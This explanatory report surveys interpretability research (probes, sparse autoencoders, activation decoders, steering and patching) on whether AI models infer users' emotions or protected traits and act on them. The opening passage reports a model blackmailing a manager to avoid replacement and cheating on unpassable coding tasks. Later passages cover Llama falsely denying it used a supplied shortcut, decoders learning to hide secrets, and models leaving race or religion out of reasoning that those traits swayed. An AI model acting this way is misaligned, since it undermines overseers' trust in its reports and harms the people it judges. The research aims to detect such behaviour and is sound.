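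Steering the model along the emotion directions changed its behaviour. In one test, an assistant learns that a new system will replace it and that the manager in charge is having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed the manager in 22% of runs. Adding a small amount of "desperate" to its activations raised the rate to 72%, and adding "calm" instead reduced it to zero. In coding tasks that no honest solution could pass, the model cheated about 5% of the time with "desperate" strongly suppressed and about 70% with it strongly increased. These experiments concern the emotions of the assistant as a character, so they do not show that an estimate of the user's mood changes the answer. However, on one of the coding tasks, steering towards desperation made the model cheat more although nothing in the text sounded desperate, so an emotion can influence behaviour without any sign of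 it in the text.

All these directions track the emotion relevant to the current words. The researchers also looked for a lasting record of how someone feels, readable at every token, even while that person talks about something else. To find one, they used the classifier for unexpressed emotions that turned out to have learned quirks of its training data.

The probe was right on 76% of held-out dialogues with a hidden emotion, compared with 6.7% by chance. But those dialogues came from the same prompts as the training dialogues and shared their quirks, so testing on them could not reveal the problem. It showed up only on ordinary documents, where the probe barely responded. A tester therefore needs natural data as well as new people and topics.

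Other emotion research points to the same weakness. Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, derived an emotion space for Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Ministral from artificial sentences. On human-written text in five languages, probes restricted to this space averaged only 39% to 47% accuracy, depending on the model and whether the text was in English. The researchers consider this good evidence of a universal structure, and the directions did match well across datasets, but probes this inaccurate would be a poor basis for telling a regulator what a model infers about a particular employee.

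### How close this comes to the banned inferences

None of these results concerns an inference that the AI Act clearly bans. Sofroniew and colleagues studied emotion inferred from text, which the Commission leaves outside point (f). Point (g) does not list gender or class. It does list race, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's models inferred race from surnames, and Hu and colleagues' models inferred it from written descriptions, neither of which is biometric data. This research shows that language models form such estimates and how to find them, but a regulator concerned with voices and faces needs other evidence.

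The closest study on emotion in voices is *Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Singh and colleagues, 2026). It used recordings of the same sentences in seven styles, including happy, sad, confused and whispered, so the probes could not identify the style from the words. There were only four speakers. The researchers trained each probe on three, tested it on the fourth, and repeated this for every speaker. In all four models, accuracy peaked at 82% to 85% in the later part of the audio encoder, compared with 14% by chance.

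One of the models was Whisper, which its developers trained only to transcribe speech. Its encoder did not need a separate label such as "sad" for this task, yet a probe could read the speaking style with about 83% accuracy. The encoder receives only sound, so a question in the prompt cannot have caused the result. Together with the emotions that Harwath and colleagues read from Gemma and Inkling, this suggests that providers of models that accept speech should expect probes to find something about tone.

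The models varied greatly in how they used this information. Koduru and colleagues asked three of them to describe the speaker's tone. Qwen2.5-Omni got 54% right and Qwen2-Audio only 20%, although probes on Qwen2-Audio still scored 78% to 80% through to its last layer. For almost a third of the sentences, Qwen2-Audio gave the same tone for all seven versions. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to training, because Qwen2.5-Omni was also trained to produce speech, for which information about how people sound is useful. The provider of a model like Qwen2-Audio would have a weak case for non-occurrence but promising initial evidence of non-use. It would still have to test the minutes, since a model that describes tone badly when asked might use it in other ways.

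Other speech studies mostly concern attributes that the bans don't cover. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) reported that probes identified the speaker's sex with a score of 0.998 out of 1 at both the eighth layer and the last. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) examined sex, age and accent in three speech recognition models. An accent may hint at ethnic origin, but a provider should not treat a finding about one as a finding about the other.

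The research closest to point (g) is on faces. In the study of image networks with at most 128 pictures per group, the most common errors at one layer were in age group, with race and gender correct. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026) found units associated with seven racial groups in the image encoders of two general models, InternVL2-8B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. Both results concern what the networks encode about race, and neither shows that a chat assistant sorts people by race while it describes a photograph.

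Even when a model infers a trait from a photograph, it may not be using biometric data. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) tested four models on more than 800 images of people whose gender was unclear. The models' internal associations often differed from the gender in their descriptions, which is a good reason not to rely on outputs alone. But changing the clothes from blue to pink greatly weakened the internal association with men. If a model similarly inferred someone's religion from a headscarf, point (g) would probably not apply, so the tester has to vary the clothes and the face separately to see which one the model used.

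None of these probe studies of voices and faces covers religion, political opinions or trade union membership. Datta and colleagues examined sexual orientation, but in the pictures that models produced rather than in the models' activations.

### Why a failed probe does not show absence

A probe that does no better than guessing has failed to read one attribute, in one form, at one place in the model. *Excess Separability* therefore treats a negative result as weak evidence that the attribute is absent. The attribute may be there in a form the probe cannot read. For example, suppose two activations are both 1 or both −1 when a speaker is irritated, and have opposite signs when the speaker is calm. Together, the two activations show whether the speaker is irritated, but no weighted sum of them separates the two groups, so a linear probe cannot find the pattern.

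A small neural network used as a probe could detect non-linear encoding that a linear probe would miss. Hewitt and Liang's results are a reason for caution when such a probe succeeds, since it may have memorised its examples. This is much less of a concern when a developer wants to show that something is absent, so the developer should then use the strongest probes it can train. Koduru and colleagues compared linear probes with small networks at 19 places in their four models, and the networks were never meaningfully better. Non-linear encoding may therefore be uncommon for speaking style, but this result is little evidence about other attributes.

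The tester may also read the wrong layer. In the encoder-free audio model, probes identified the speaker well from about the third layer to the eighth, but much less well near the end. In Chroma-4B, one of the models that Koduru and colleagues studied, probe accuracy for speaking style fell from 85% in the audio encoder to about 58% where the next component begins, recovered to 80% twelve layers later, and then dropped to 60%. A developer who read only the low points could report that most of the information had gone. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) found the clearest signals about speakers in the first seven layers of two models, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues worked two-thirds of the way through theirs. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) studied emotion in models that accept text, sound and images, and found that probes read best at a different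 layer from the one where steering works best, so the most readable layer may not be the one that matters most for the output.

The choice of position in the recording causes similar trouble. Many speech studies average the activations over a whole recording, which can hide a sharp tone that lasts half a second. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* acknowledges as a limitation that its averages included the silence that software added to pad short clips to 30 seconds. For a sentence as short as Ana's "Fine, I'll do it", most of that average would come from silence.

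The hardest case is information that the model leaves at earlier tokens and retrieves when needed. For every token, attention computes a key and a value. The value holds the content to pass on, and later tokens can retrieve it if their queries match the key. Sofroniew and colleagues saw signs of this retrieval when a prompt described two people with different emotions and later referred back to one of them. At that reference, the person's emotion was weak in the early layers and grew stronger in later ones. The researchers suggest that a lasting emotional state, if the model has one, may exist only in these keys and values or in non-linear form, which would explain why their probe for it failed.

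When processing a recording of a staff meeting, the model could register Ana's sharp tone at minute 12, keep that information in the activations at those tokens, and retrieve it only while writing the line about her task. A probe applied at the end of the recording would not find it. The provider would have to probe both the tokens where Ana speaks and the tokens where the model writes about her. For the second set, the probe would have to use a direction for someone other than the current speaker.

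Before reporting a negative result, a developer can test whether the same type of probe, applied to the same recordings and layers, recovers the speaker's sex, which is usually easy to read. If it can't, its failure to recover irritation is not evidence that the model doesn't infer it. Passing this test is necessary but not sufficient, since irritation is brief and harder to detect. A probe can also find only the attribute in its training labels, so a probe for anger will not reveal that the model has classified Ana as disloyal.

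## Reading activations without listing the attributes in advance

Unlike probes, sparse autoencoders and decoders don't require testers to list attributes in advance. Sparse autoencoders split activations into thousands of candidate features for a tester to look through. Decoders are language models trained to describe activations in words.

### Splitting activations into features

An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and has to reproduce each list of activations as a weighted sum of only a few of them. Suppose the list is (1.2, 3, 1.6) and the dictionary has eight directions, including (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0, 1, 0). The list equals 2 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) + 3 × (0, 1, 0), so the autoencoder can describe it with two features and leave the other six at zero. The dictionary has more directions than the list has activations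 because, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains, researchers suspect that models represent more features than they can keep fully separate.

Nobody specifies in advance what the autoencoder's directions should mean, so it could find a feature for "disloyal" that no tester had thought of. But the features still need labels. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, another Transluce paper, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) labeled features automatically, both for sparse autoencoders and for a similar dictionary of their own. For each direction, they collected the passages that activated it most strongly and had a language model describe what they had in common. They then checked how well the description predicted where the direction would be active in new passages.

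Such labels can be misleading. Their own dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B had 32,768 directions. In one example with a male user, the relevant directions included one labelled as the name "Luis" and another as the word "Jeff". A tester who searched the labels for "male" or "gender" would have missed both.

### Training a decoder

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) introduced LatentQA, the task of answering, in natural language, open-ended questions about a model's activations. A decoder, often a copy of the model under study, produces the answers. A tester runs the model on a conversation and saves the activations. The decoder then receives a row of question marks followed by a question, such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?" As the decoder processes the question marks, the tester replaces its activations for them with the saved ones. Training adjusts a small set of added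 parameters until the decoder answers correctly.

The tester therefore needs examples where the right answer is known. In *LatentQA*, the training conversations include an instruction that determines how the model behaves, so the answer can be taken from that instruction. *Activation Oracles* (2025) extended the approach to decoders meant to answer any question about activations, including questions very unlike those in training. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), the standard training method also trains the decoder on yes-or-no tasks and on predicting the words before or after the saved activations.

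### What Llama infers about its users

Choi and colleagues trained decoders to report what Llama 3.1 8B and 70B infer about their users. They chose 80 categories of attribute, from gender to exercise habits, each with 3 to 20 possible values. Other models wrote system prompts (the instructions a chatbot receives before the user's message) that revealed a value, and user messages that were hard to answer well without knowing it. For example, one system prompt mentions that the user exercises a few times each month, and the user asks how many calories to eat per day.

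Choi and colleagues kept an example only if Llama's replies reflected the intended value, and reflected it more than replies generated without the system prompt. The second condition matters because Llama defaults to some values, such as the user living in the United States. This left 78,964 examples for the smaller model and 109,514 for the larger one. Other models turned these examples into questions and answers for the decoders.

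During training, the decoder received activations only from the user's message. The question about calories doesn't mention how often the user exercises, so the decoder can reliably answer "monthly" only if Llama has carried that information over from the system prompt. The researchers also trained decoders without six of the categories, including gender, age and religion. On all but one of the test sets, these decoders reported unfamiliar attributes at least as accurately as Llama did when asked an open question.

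The researchers set two tests for a decoder. Consistency means that the decoder's answers match the model's revealed belief, which another model judged from replies to indirect questions. Control means that when someone changes the activations to alter the decoder's answer, the model's behaviour changes to match.

The most realistic data for testing consistency came from PRISM, a collection of real conversations with people who had completed a survey about themselves. The decoder for the smaller model identified users' gender correctly 61% of the time, while asking the model directly gave the correct answer 56% of the time. The decoder matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time. The 73% matters more to an auditor, who wants to know what the model infers even when the inference is wrong. A probe trained on users' actual genders matched the revealed belief less often than the decoder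 did, so a tester who trains probes only on true labels may miss some of the model's mistaken inferences.

But the evidence from real conversations is narrow. Many indirect questions led Llama to make the same assumption whoever the user was. For instance, when asked to write a story about the user, it almost always made the main character female. Choi and colleagues found only two usable questions, which asked for a mock Wikipedia biography and an obituary, and kept only conversations where the two answers implied the same gender. For every other attribute, and for the 70B model, they found only heavily biased questions.

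For the larger model, they could therefore compare the decoder only with users' actual genders. The decoder was right 47% of the time. Asking the model directly gave the right answer 26% of the time with an open question and 6% with multiple choice. In a group with equal numbers of men and women, always answering "female" would be right about as often. The result is better evidence that direct questions fail on larger models than that the decoder works.

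To test whether they could control Llama's behaviour, the researchers adjusted its activations in 20 small steps until the decoder gave a chosen answer, such as Lebanon instead of Switzerland, and then let Llama finish its reply. When the decoder read one middle layer, its answer changed readily, but Llama's behaviour changed much less. When the decoder read every layer, Llama usually acted on the new attribute. The two designs read attributes about equally well, though. A single layer may be enough to reveal an inference, while other layers still pass the original value on to later words.

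The decoders passed another test they had not been trained for. When the researchers strengthened the neurons associated with France, India or South Korea, the decoders' answers shifted along with Llama's. This is good evidence that the decoders respond to something Llama uses.

However, the decoders' training limits their use for the non-occurrence claim, because every training example came from a reply that revealed the attribute. The decoders never practised on estimates that leave the reply unchanged. They might report such estimates anyway, but a test against revealed belief cannot show whether they do. Choi and colleagues also gave their decoders multiple-choice questions that listed only values of the attribute, so the decoders could not answer that Llama had made no inference. A provider should add that option and count how often the decoder chooses it.

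### Information that models do not report

Huang and colleagues made decoders easier to check by limiting what they receive. An encoder first reduces the activations at each token to the 16 most active directions in its dictionary, without receiving the question. The decoder receives only these directions and the question. The researchers first trained both parts on ordinary web text, where the decoder predicted 16 tokens at a time from the reduced activations for the previous 16. They then trained the decoder on Choi and colleagues' data, leaving out gender and age. With enough web text in the first stage, the decoder identified these two attributes about as well as an ordinary decoder that received all the activations.

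The method also revealed things that the model misreported. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B for prime numbers it had not memorised, such as the 9,973rd, and gave it the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to say it had used clever mathematics instead. The decoders revealed the hint far more often than Llama's own answers did, though the version without the 16-direction limit did best. A provider that only asks its assistant whether it considered Ana's tone could likewise get a false denial.

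The decoder receives so few directions that a tester can check a surprising answer against their labels. When asked why Llama refused harmful requests, the decoder cited legal liability about half the time, whereas Llama usually cites the user's safety. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active directions had a label that mentioned legal contexts. Huang and colleagues count this as independent support for the decoder's answer, but the support is weak because the requests concerned crimes such as robbing a bank and would probably activate directions related to law whatever the reason for refusing.

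A better example is Llama's frequent error of answering that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. The decoder mentioned times and dates in about 30% of these cases, while directions related to dates were active more than 90% of the time. Earlier research had found that suppressing neurons associated with dates corrects this mistake, so the decoder's mentions of dates agree with experimental evidence about the cause of the error.

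### Descriptions without a question

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to read activations without asking a question about them, since a question can suggest its own answer. The method trains two models together. The first model describes the activations at a single token and layer in a few short paragraphs, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. A description receives a higher reward when the rebuilt activations match the originals more closely. After training, the rebuilt activations captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

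The descriptions for Claude models mentioned users' gender or occupation when the context implied it. The same tool suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 had taken an English-speaking user for a native Russian speaker. In all five language-switching conversations the researchers examined, the descriptions mentioned the new language well before the model used it, and they almost never mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers point out that it is hard to think of a question that would have led a tester to this discovery.

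### Guessing from the text

A decoder is a capable language model. If it can work out from the activations what the user wrote, it can make its own inference about the user and report it as an inference by the model under study.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) shows how serious this problem is. The researchers tested decoders on factual questions, such as which currency a country uses, and compared them with the same models given only the text. For Llama, both averaged 64% accuracy. For Ministral, the decoder averaged 61% and the text-only model 68%. The researchers also trained a model to reconstruct the text from Llama's activations. Answers based on the reconstructed text were about as accurate as the decoder's on most types of question.

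The researchers then trained Llama on facts about invented people and used a decoder that had not been trained on those facts to read its activations. The decoder gave the right country 72% of the time when people's attributes fitted their names, but 3% of the time when the attributes were shuffled, although Llama had learned the shuffled facts. The decoder had apparently inferred the countries from the names. In the reverse experiment, a decoder trained on facts about invented people named their favourite food correctly 45% of the time, even though the model it was reading had never learned about them.

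The problem does not affect every result. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had Qwen3-8B read blog posts, old books and essays by people with nine different native languages. They asked it for the blogger's age group, the book's period or the essay writer's native language, using 32 wordings of the question. For almost every wording, Qwen answered more accurately from descriptions of its activations than from the text. The activations seem to have contained inferences that Qwen could not or would not state. However, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the text contained clues that a better reader could use, and the model that wrote the descriptions may have made some of the inferences.

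To guard against this, a provider can give the decoder's base model the text and the question without the activations, and credit the decoder only with what it adds. The provider should also test cases where the model's assumption differs from what the text suggests, like the Russian example. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) checks a related method by swapping the activations while keeping the candidate answers fixed, to see whether the results change. For Ana, the provider could swap activations from her sharp "Fine, I'll do it" with those from a calm recording of the same words. The words could not explain any change in the decoder's answer. The decoder might still be judging her tone for itself, so the provider should also train a second decoder on the earliest layer, where the assistant has done little processing. If the second decoder does just as well, the inference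 may come from the decoder rather than the assistant.

### Invented answers

Decoders also produce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions of Claude's activations often contained false details, such as the name of a historical source that the text did not mention. Claims about general themes were true more often than specific ones, and claims that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. Anyone can find errors about the text by comparing the description with it, but nobody can check a claim like "the model thinks Ana is annoyed" this way.

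A good reconstruction score is little help in deciding whether "irritated" or "calm" is the right word. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests, deleting true claims from a description increased the reconstruction error more than deleting false ones, but only on average. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this more strictly. The true description gave a better reconstruction than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When it was compared with fluent versions of itself that had one to four claims falsified, it gave the better reconstruction only 56% to 64% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

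More training may not reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same during training. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that unsupported details became more common, though more slowly when they trained for descriptions that identify a range of possible activations instead of a single one. Bazzani and Mossing rewarded claims that a judge model could confirm and penalised those it could refute. Doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague, but doing it in a short final phase substantially reduced false claims without that drawback.

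Decoders that answer questions are also sensitive to wording. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests, simple rephrasing changed their scores by up to ten percentage points. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) took sensible precautions when asking a decoder whether a model believed it was in a test or in real use. It read the activations at three depths and swapped the order of the two answers. A provider should do the same with "irritated" and "calm", and include recordings in which listeners hear no emotion. If the decoder reports irritation in 20% of those, finding it in 22% of real meetings would mean very little.

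### Learned blind spots

A decoder can also learn to leave something out. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained versions of Qwen3-8B to hint at a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it. A decoder trained on the original Qwen named the secret word 94% of the time. The rate was 71% for decoders trained on a version with a different secret and 35% for those trained on the version with the same secret. The effect was smaller for versions trained to refuse questions about the secret, which were harder for every decoder to read.

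Probes could still find the word in the decoders' own activations. The decoders had received the information and learned not to report it.

This is worrying for a provider that has trained its assistant never to comment on employees' moods. The obvious way to build a decoder is to train a copy of that assistant on its activations, but the copy may never mention moods either. The provider should also train a decoder from a version of the model that predates this training and compare the two. It can test both on cases with a known answer, for example by telling the assistant in its instructions that a speaker is irritated. If a probe finds irritation in the activations but a decoder never reports it, that decoder's failure to mention moods is not evidence that the assistant hasn't inferred them.

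### What full coverage would require

To show that a model makes no unlisted inferences, a developer would have to read every token and layer with a tool that misses nothing, and none of these tools is close to that thorough. Decoders that answer questions depend on the tester to ask the right ones, and sparse autoencoders have gaps that are hard to predict. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a model with a planted motive, their sparse autoencoder had a feature for one resulting habit, adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the motive.

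Descriptions written without a question leave 20% to 40% of the variation in the activations unexplained, and a faint estimate of Ana's mood could easily be in that remainder. Bazzani and Mossing warn that training can even remove useful information from the descriptions, because it rewards them for helping to rebuild the activations, whether or not they help an auditor. In their experiments, descriptions became less informative about a book's period as training continued, although the rebuilt activations kept improving.

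The amount of computation required is another obstacle. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write. Gemma divides an hour of speech into 90,000 pieces, so describing all of them at a single layer would take about 45 million tokens. Reading only a sample takes less computation but can miss brief signals. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests, Claude wrote that it suspected a test, yet the suspicion did not appear even in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Averaging the activations over longer stretches also reduces computation but, as with probes, can hide brief signals. Bazzani and Mossing found that it hid a secret word whose traces were concentrated at one point.

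The two bans do not require the provider to rule out every inference. But a model might represent Ana as "difficult" or "uncooperative" instead of "angry", and the Commission's broad reading of "emotion" might cover those categories too. An open search is most useful for finding them, and the provider can then test for them with probes and paired recordings.

The provider would first have to adapt these tools to audio and images, because all the decoder studies described here used text. A decoder trained on written conversations may be unable to read a model's representation of a voice or a face. It would have to report tone correctly on recordings where the model is known to have detected it before the provider could treat an output that omits Ana's tone as evidence that the model did not detect it.

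## Testing whether the inference changes what the model does

A provider that finds an estimate of Ana's irritation in the meeting assistant's activations can still claim that the estimate doesn't change the minutes, which is the non-use claim. Paired recordings alone can't show whether a change in the minutes comes from the estimate or from something else about her voice. To separate the two, a tester has to change the estimate inside the model while keeping the recording the same. Researchers call this a causal intervention, and the tester must be able to edit the model's activations to do it.

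### Steering, ablation and patching

Suppose the tester has a direction for irritation, v = (0.6, 0, 0.8), with length 1. At one token of Ana's sharp "Fine, I'll do it", the activations are h = (2, 0, 1), so the irritation score is h · v = 2. When she says the same words calmly, the activations are c = (0.5, 1, 0.25) and the score is 0.5. The tester edits the activations from the sharp version and lets the model continue writing the minutes.

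| Intervention | Formula | New activations | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, with α = 3 | h + αv | (3.8, 0, 3.4) | 5 |
| Ablation | h − (h · v)v | (0.8, 0, −0.6) | 0 |
| Patching the score | h + (c · v − h · v)v | (1.1, 0, −0.2) | 0.5 |
| Patching everything | c | (0.5, 1, 0.25) | 0.5 |

If steering changes the minutes, that shows later layers can respond to the direction. But a score of 5 may be higher than any real recording produces, so the result doesn't show that Ana's actual score of 2 had any effect.

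Ablation removes the direction, which sets its score to zero. If the minutes change, they probably depended on the estimate, but the edit may also have damaged the model. The tester should make random changes of the same size and check that they affect the minutes less. Zero can also be an unnatural score, as it is here, because even calm speech scores 0.5.

Patching copies activations from one run into another. Copying all the activations at this token and layer tests whether the difference between the two recordings passes through them, but that difference may include volume and speed as well as irritation. Copying only the score tests the estimate more specifically, using a value the model itself produces. If the model uses the estimate, the minutes should become more like those for the calm recording.

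In the earlier invented example, the minutes mentioned an objection for 1,640 of 2,000 calm recordings and 1,540 irritated ones. The provider could rerun the irritated recordings with the calm scores patched in. If the number of mentions rises to 1,630, most of the gap depended on the estimate, and the claim that the model does not use it fails. If the number rises only to 1,545, most of the gap has another cause, such as volume or a second encoding of irritation that the direction does not capture.

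### Changing what a chatbot assumes about its user

The dashboard in Chen and colleagues' 2024 study showed people the estimates that LLaMa2Chat-13B, an early chatbot from Meta, made of their age, gender, education and socio-economic status. It also let them change these estimates through steering.

To test the controls, the researchers wrote 30 questions for each attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They steered the model towards opposite values, for instance an adolescent and an older adult, using directions from the probes trained without the phrase "I think the age of this user is". GPT-4 then judged which answer belonged to which user. It was right for 93% to 100% of the questions, depending on the attribute, against 50% for guessing. The probes trained with the phrase were slightly more accurate, but steering along their directions succeeded for only 80% to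 93% of the questions. The most accurate probe may therefore be the wrong one for testing whether the model uses an inference.

In one case, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. When the researchers steered it towards treating the user as having low socio-economic status, it said there were no direct flights. An assumption about income can evidently change the facts a user receives, and the user would have no way of noticing. However, the researchers chose the strength of the steering and applied it at ten layers, so the experiment doesn't show how often the model's own estimates have such effects.

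In *What Kind of User Are You?* (2025), Chen, Wu and colleagues extended this work to several open models with a causal mediation analysis, which treats the estimate as a link between what users write and what the model answers. To test whether users' words affect the estimate, they removed individual words from messages and measured how a probe's reading changed. Their probes, trained on simulated conversations, also identified the gender of real Reddit commenters with 89.5% accuracy. To test whether the estimate affects the answers, they steered the estimates while the models answered 120 requests.

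The estimates affected the answers in every model. Steering had the same effect as stating the attribute in the prompt, which makes it less likely that steering merely disrupted the models. When the researchers gradually raised the estimate of socio-economic status, the prices of the suggested items also rose gradually.

Together, the two halves make it likely that models use such estimates in ordinary conversations. They don't show how much of a cue's effect depends on the estimate, because the cue could also affect the answer in other ways. To measure the estimate's share of the effect, a tester has to leave the cue in place, hold the estimate fixed and see how much of the effect disappears.

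### A hiring test with realistic details

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, did this for hiring. They gave models real résumés from the information technology sector, changed the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt also included one of four differently worded instructions not to discriminate.

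With simple prompts, the four open models tested showed racial gaps of less than 2 percentage points. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across all the tests, the gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black and female candidates. Meta's text mentions people from all backgrounds, but removing such phrases made little difference.

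The gap vanished when the commercial models had to explain their reasoning before deciding, but came back when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. A provider that had tested only the simple prompts could have claimed, wrongly but in good faith, that race did not affect the model's decisions. The meeting assistant's provider should therefore test with its customers' actual instructions, including ones that force the model to leave things out, such as "keep the minutes to half a page".

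The researchers then edited the four open models' activations. They used an existing set of short invented scenarios, unrelated to the résumés, to find a direction for race and another for gender at every layer. For race, they averaged the activations for each group, subtracted one average from the other, divided each number by how much that activation normally varies, and scaled the result to a length of 1. They call this direction u. While the model read the résumés, they applied the following edit at every layer and token, for both directions:

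h − (h · u − b)u

Here b is the midpoint between the two groups' average scores. For example, if irritated speech scored 2 on average and calm speech 0.5, this edit would set every score to 1.25. The model still received the candidate's name, but the score along the direction no longer distinguished the two groups. In early trials, setting the scores to zero instead had worked for Gemma-2 27B and Mistral, but it left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

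After the edit, the gaps were typically below 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit reduced general ability only slightly, with scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, falling by 0.1 percentage points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma-2, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. In settings without a gap, the share of candidates the models accepted changed by at most 1.8 points, so the edit did not close the gaps by making the models accept or reject everyone.

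This is strong evidence that the models' decisions depended on an internal estimate of race or something close to it. A second test supports that reading. The researchers replaced the names with membership of an alumni network, either from a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or from Georgetown or Emory. The open models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, and the same edit largely removed the gap. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college also suggests prestige and region, but the edit used directions derived from a separate set of scenarios about race, so it would be unlikely to remove an effect of prestige.

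The hiring test would not show a breach of point (g), because names and colleges are not biometric data. Its method applies to voice recordings more easily than its numerical results do. A provider could find a direction for irritation in one set of recordings, hold the score along that direction at the midpoint while the assistant writes minutes from another set, and measure whether the minutes then differ less between calm and irritated speakers.

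### Written reasoning that omits the attribute

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text can omit factors that affect the answer. A provider therefore can't show that a model makes no use of the speaker's mood just by pointing out that its reasoning never mentions it. In the hiring study, Karvonen and Marks searched the commercial models' explanations for references to race or gender and had GPT-4o review them as well. They found none, even under conditions where the decisions clearly differed between groups.

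They also tested Claude 4 Sonnet, which its developer had trained to reason at length, in a setting where it invited Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. Changing the name reversed the decision for 63 résumés, and the model didn't acknowledge race or gender in its written reasoning in any of these cases. The researchers suggest that résumé screening may be especially prone to such omissions because a model can easily find a respectable reason for either decision, whereas a hard calculation may require it to write down the steps it depends on.

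In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for such omissions. One language model read 30 applications and proposed attributes that might influence a decision. For each attribute, the system then produced two versions of every application, one with the attribute and one without. The researchers reported an attribute if it significantly changed the decisions and the model being tested cited it as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped. They tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions.

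Every model had at least one such unmentioned influence, typically with an effect of 2 to 6 percentage points. In 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than those from the majority religion. It cited religion in only 12% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair with identical finances, it rejected one applicant, citing a high debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same ratio. The search also found influences that few testers would have listed in advance. For example, QwQ-32B favoured job applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job description didn't ask for any language.

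To check how much their method missed, the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to secretly favour or disfavour certain attributes. The method found 34 of the 40 hidden preferences. Its main weakness is that it can test only the attributes the first model proposes. It also changes the application rather than the activations, so it shows that an attribute affected the decision but not whether an internal estimate was involved. In the religion example, the application stated the applicant's faith outright, so the model did not need to infer it.

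Grok 4.1 Fast discussed demographics much more openly than the other models. One attribute related to race appeared in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In some loan decisions, its responses noted such facts and described them as irrelevant. A regulator should not accept that as proof of non-use either, since a fact described as irrelevant can still change the decision. Testing the statement requires changing the fact or the model's estimate and comparing the decisions.

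### Interventions that create the effect they find

An intervention can also suggest that a model uses an estimate when it does not. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) demonstrated this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a tiny network that turns an input x into three activations, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third. The output therefore always equals x. The first activation has no effect on the output, and the second could affect it but is always zero.

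An input of 1 gives activations of (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1. If a tester patches in the score from a run with an input of 5, along a direction that combines the first two activations equally, the activations become (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The intervention copies a difference from an activation that doesn't affect the output into one that the network doesn't normally use, which the researchers call a dormant pathway. The tester could wrongly conclude that the direction is where the network stores its input.

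They reported the same effect in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The model had to complete sentences in which two people, such as Mary and John, go somewhere and one gives something to the other. If John is the giver, the right next word is "Mary". In one part of the network, patching in all the activations from a sentence with the names in the other order slightly increased the model's preference for the right name. Patching only one direction there, one that a program had selected for its effect on the output, reduced that preference by 47%. When the researchers removed the portion of the direction that could not affect the next computation, the reduction was only 13.5%. They recommend this comparison as a check for dormant pathways.

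Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the check also rejects genuine directions. Everyone agrees that the third activation in the tiny network carries the input. Patching its value from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 gives the correct output of 5, but with the unreadable portion removed, the output is only 1.8. They also found the GPT-2 evidence weak, because the suspicious patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a large shift in preference matters even if few answers change, because several components usually contribute to an answer and three such shifts together would reverse it.

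The objection to the check seems right, but the risk of false positives remains. A tester can lower that risk by using the difference between the two input groups' averages as the direction. A dormant pathway has about the same value in both groups, so it contributes almost nothing to this difference. In the tiny network, the difference between any two runs is a multiple of (1, 0, 1), with a zero in the dormant position. Directions based on averages are therefore safer than ones that a program has optimised to change the output, which is a further reason to trust the hiring result.

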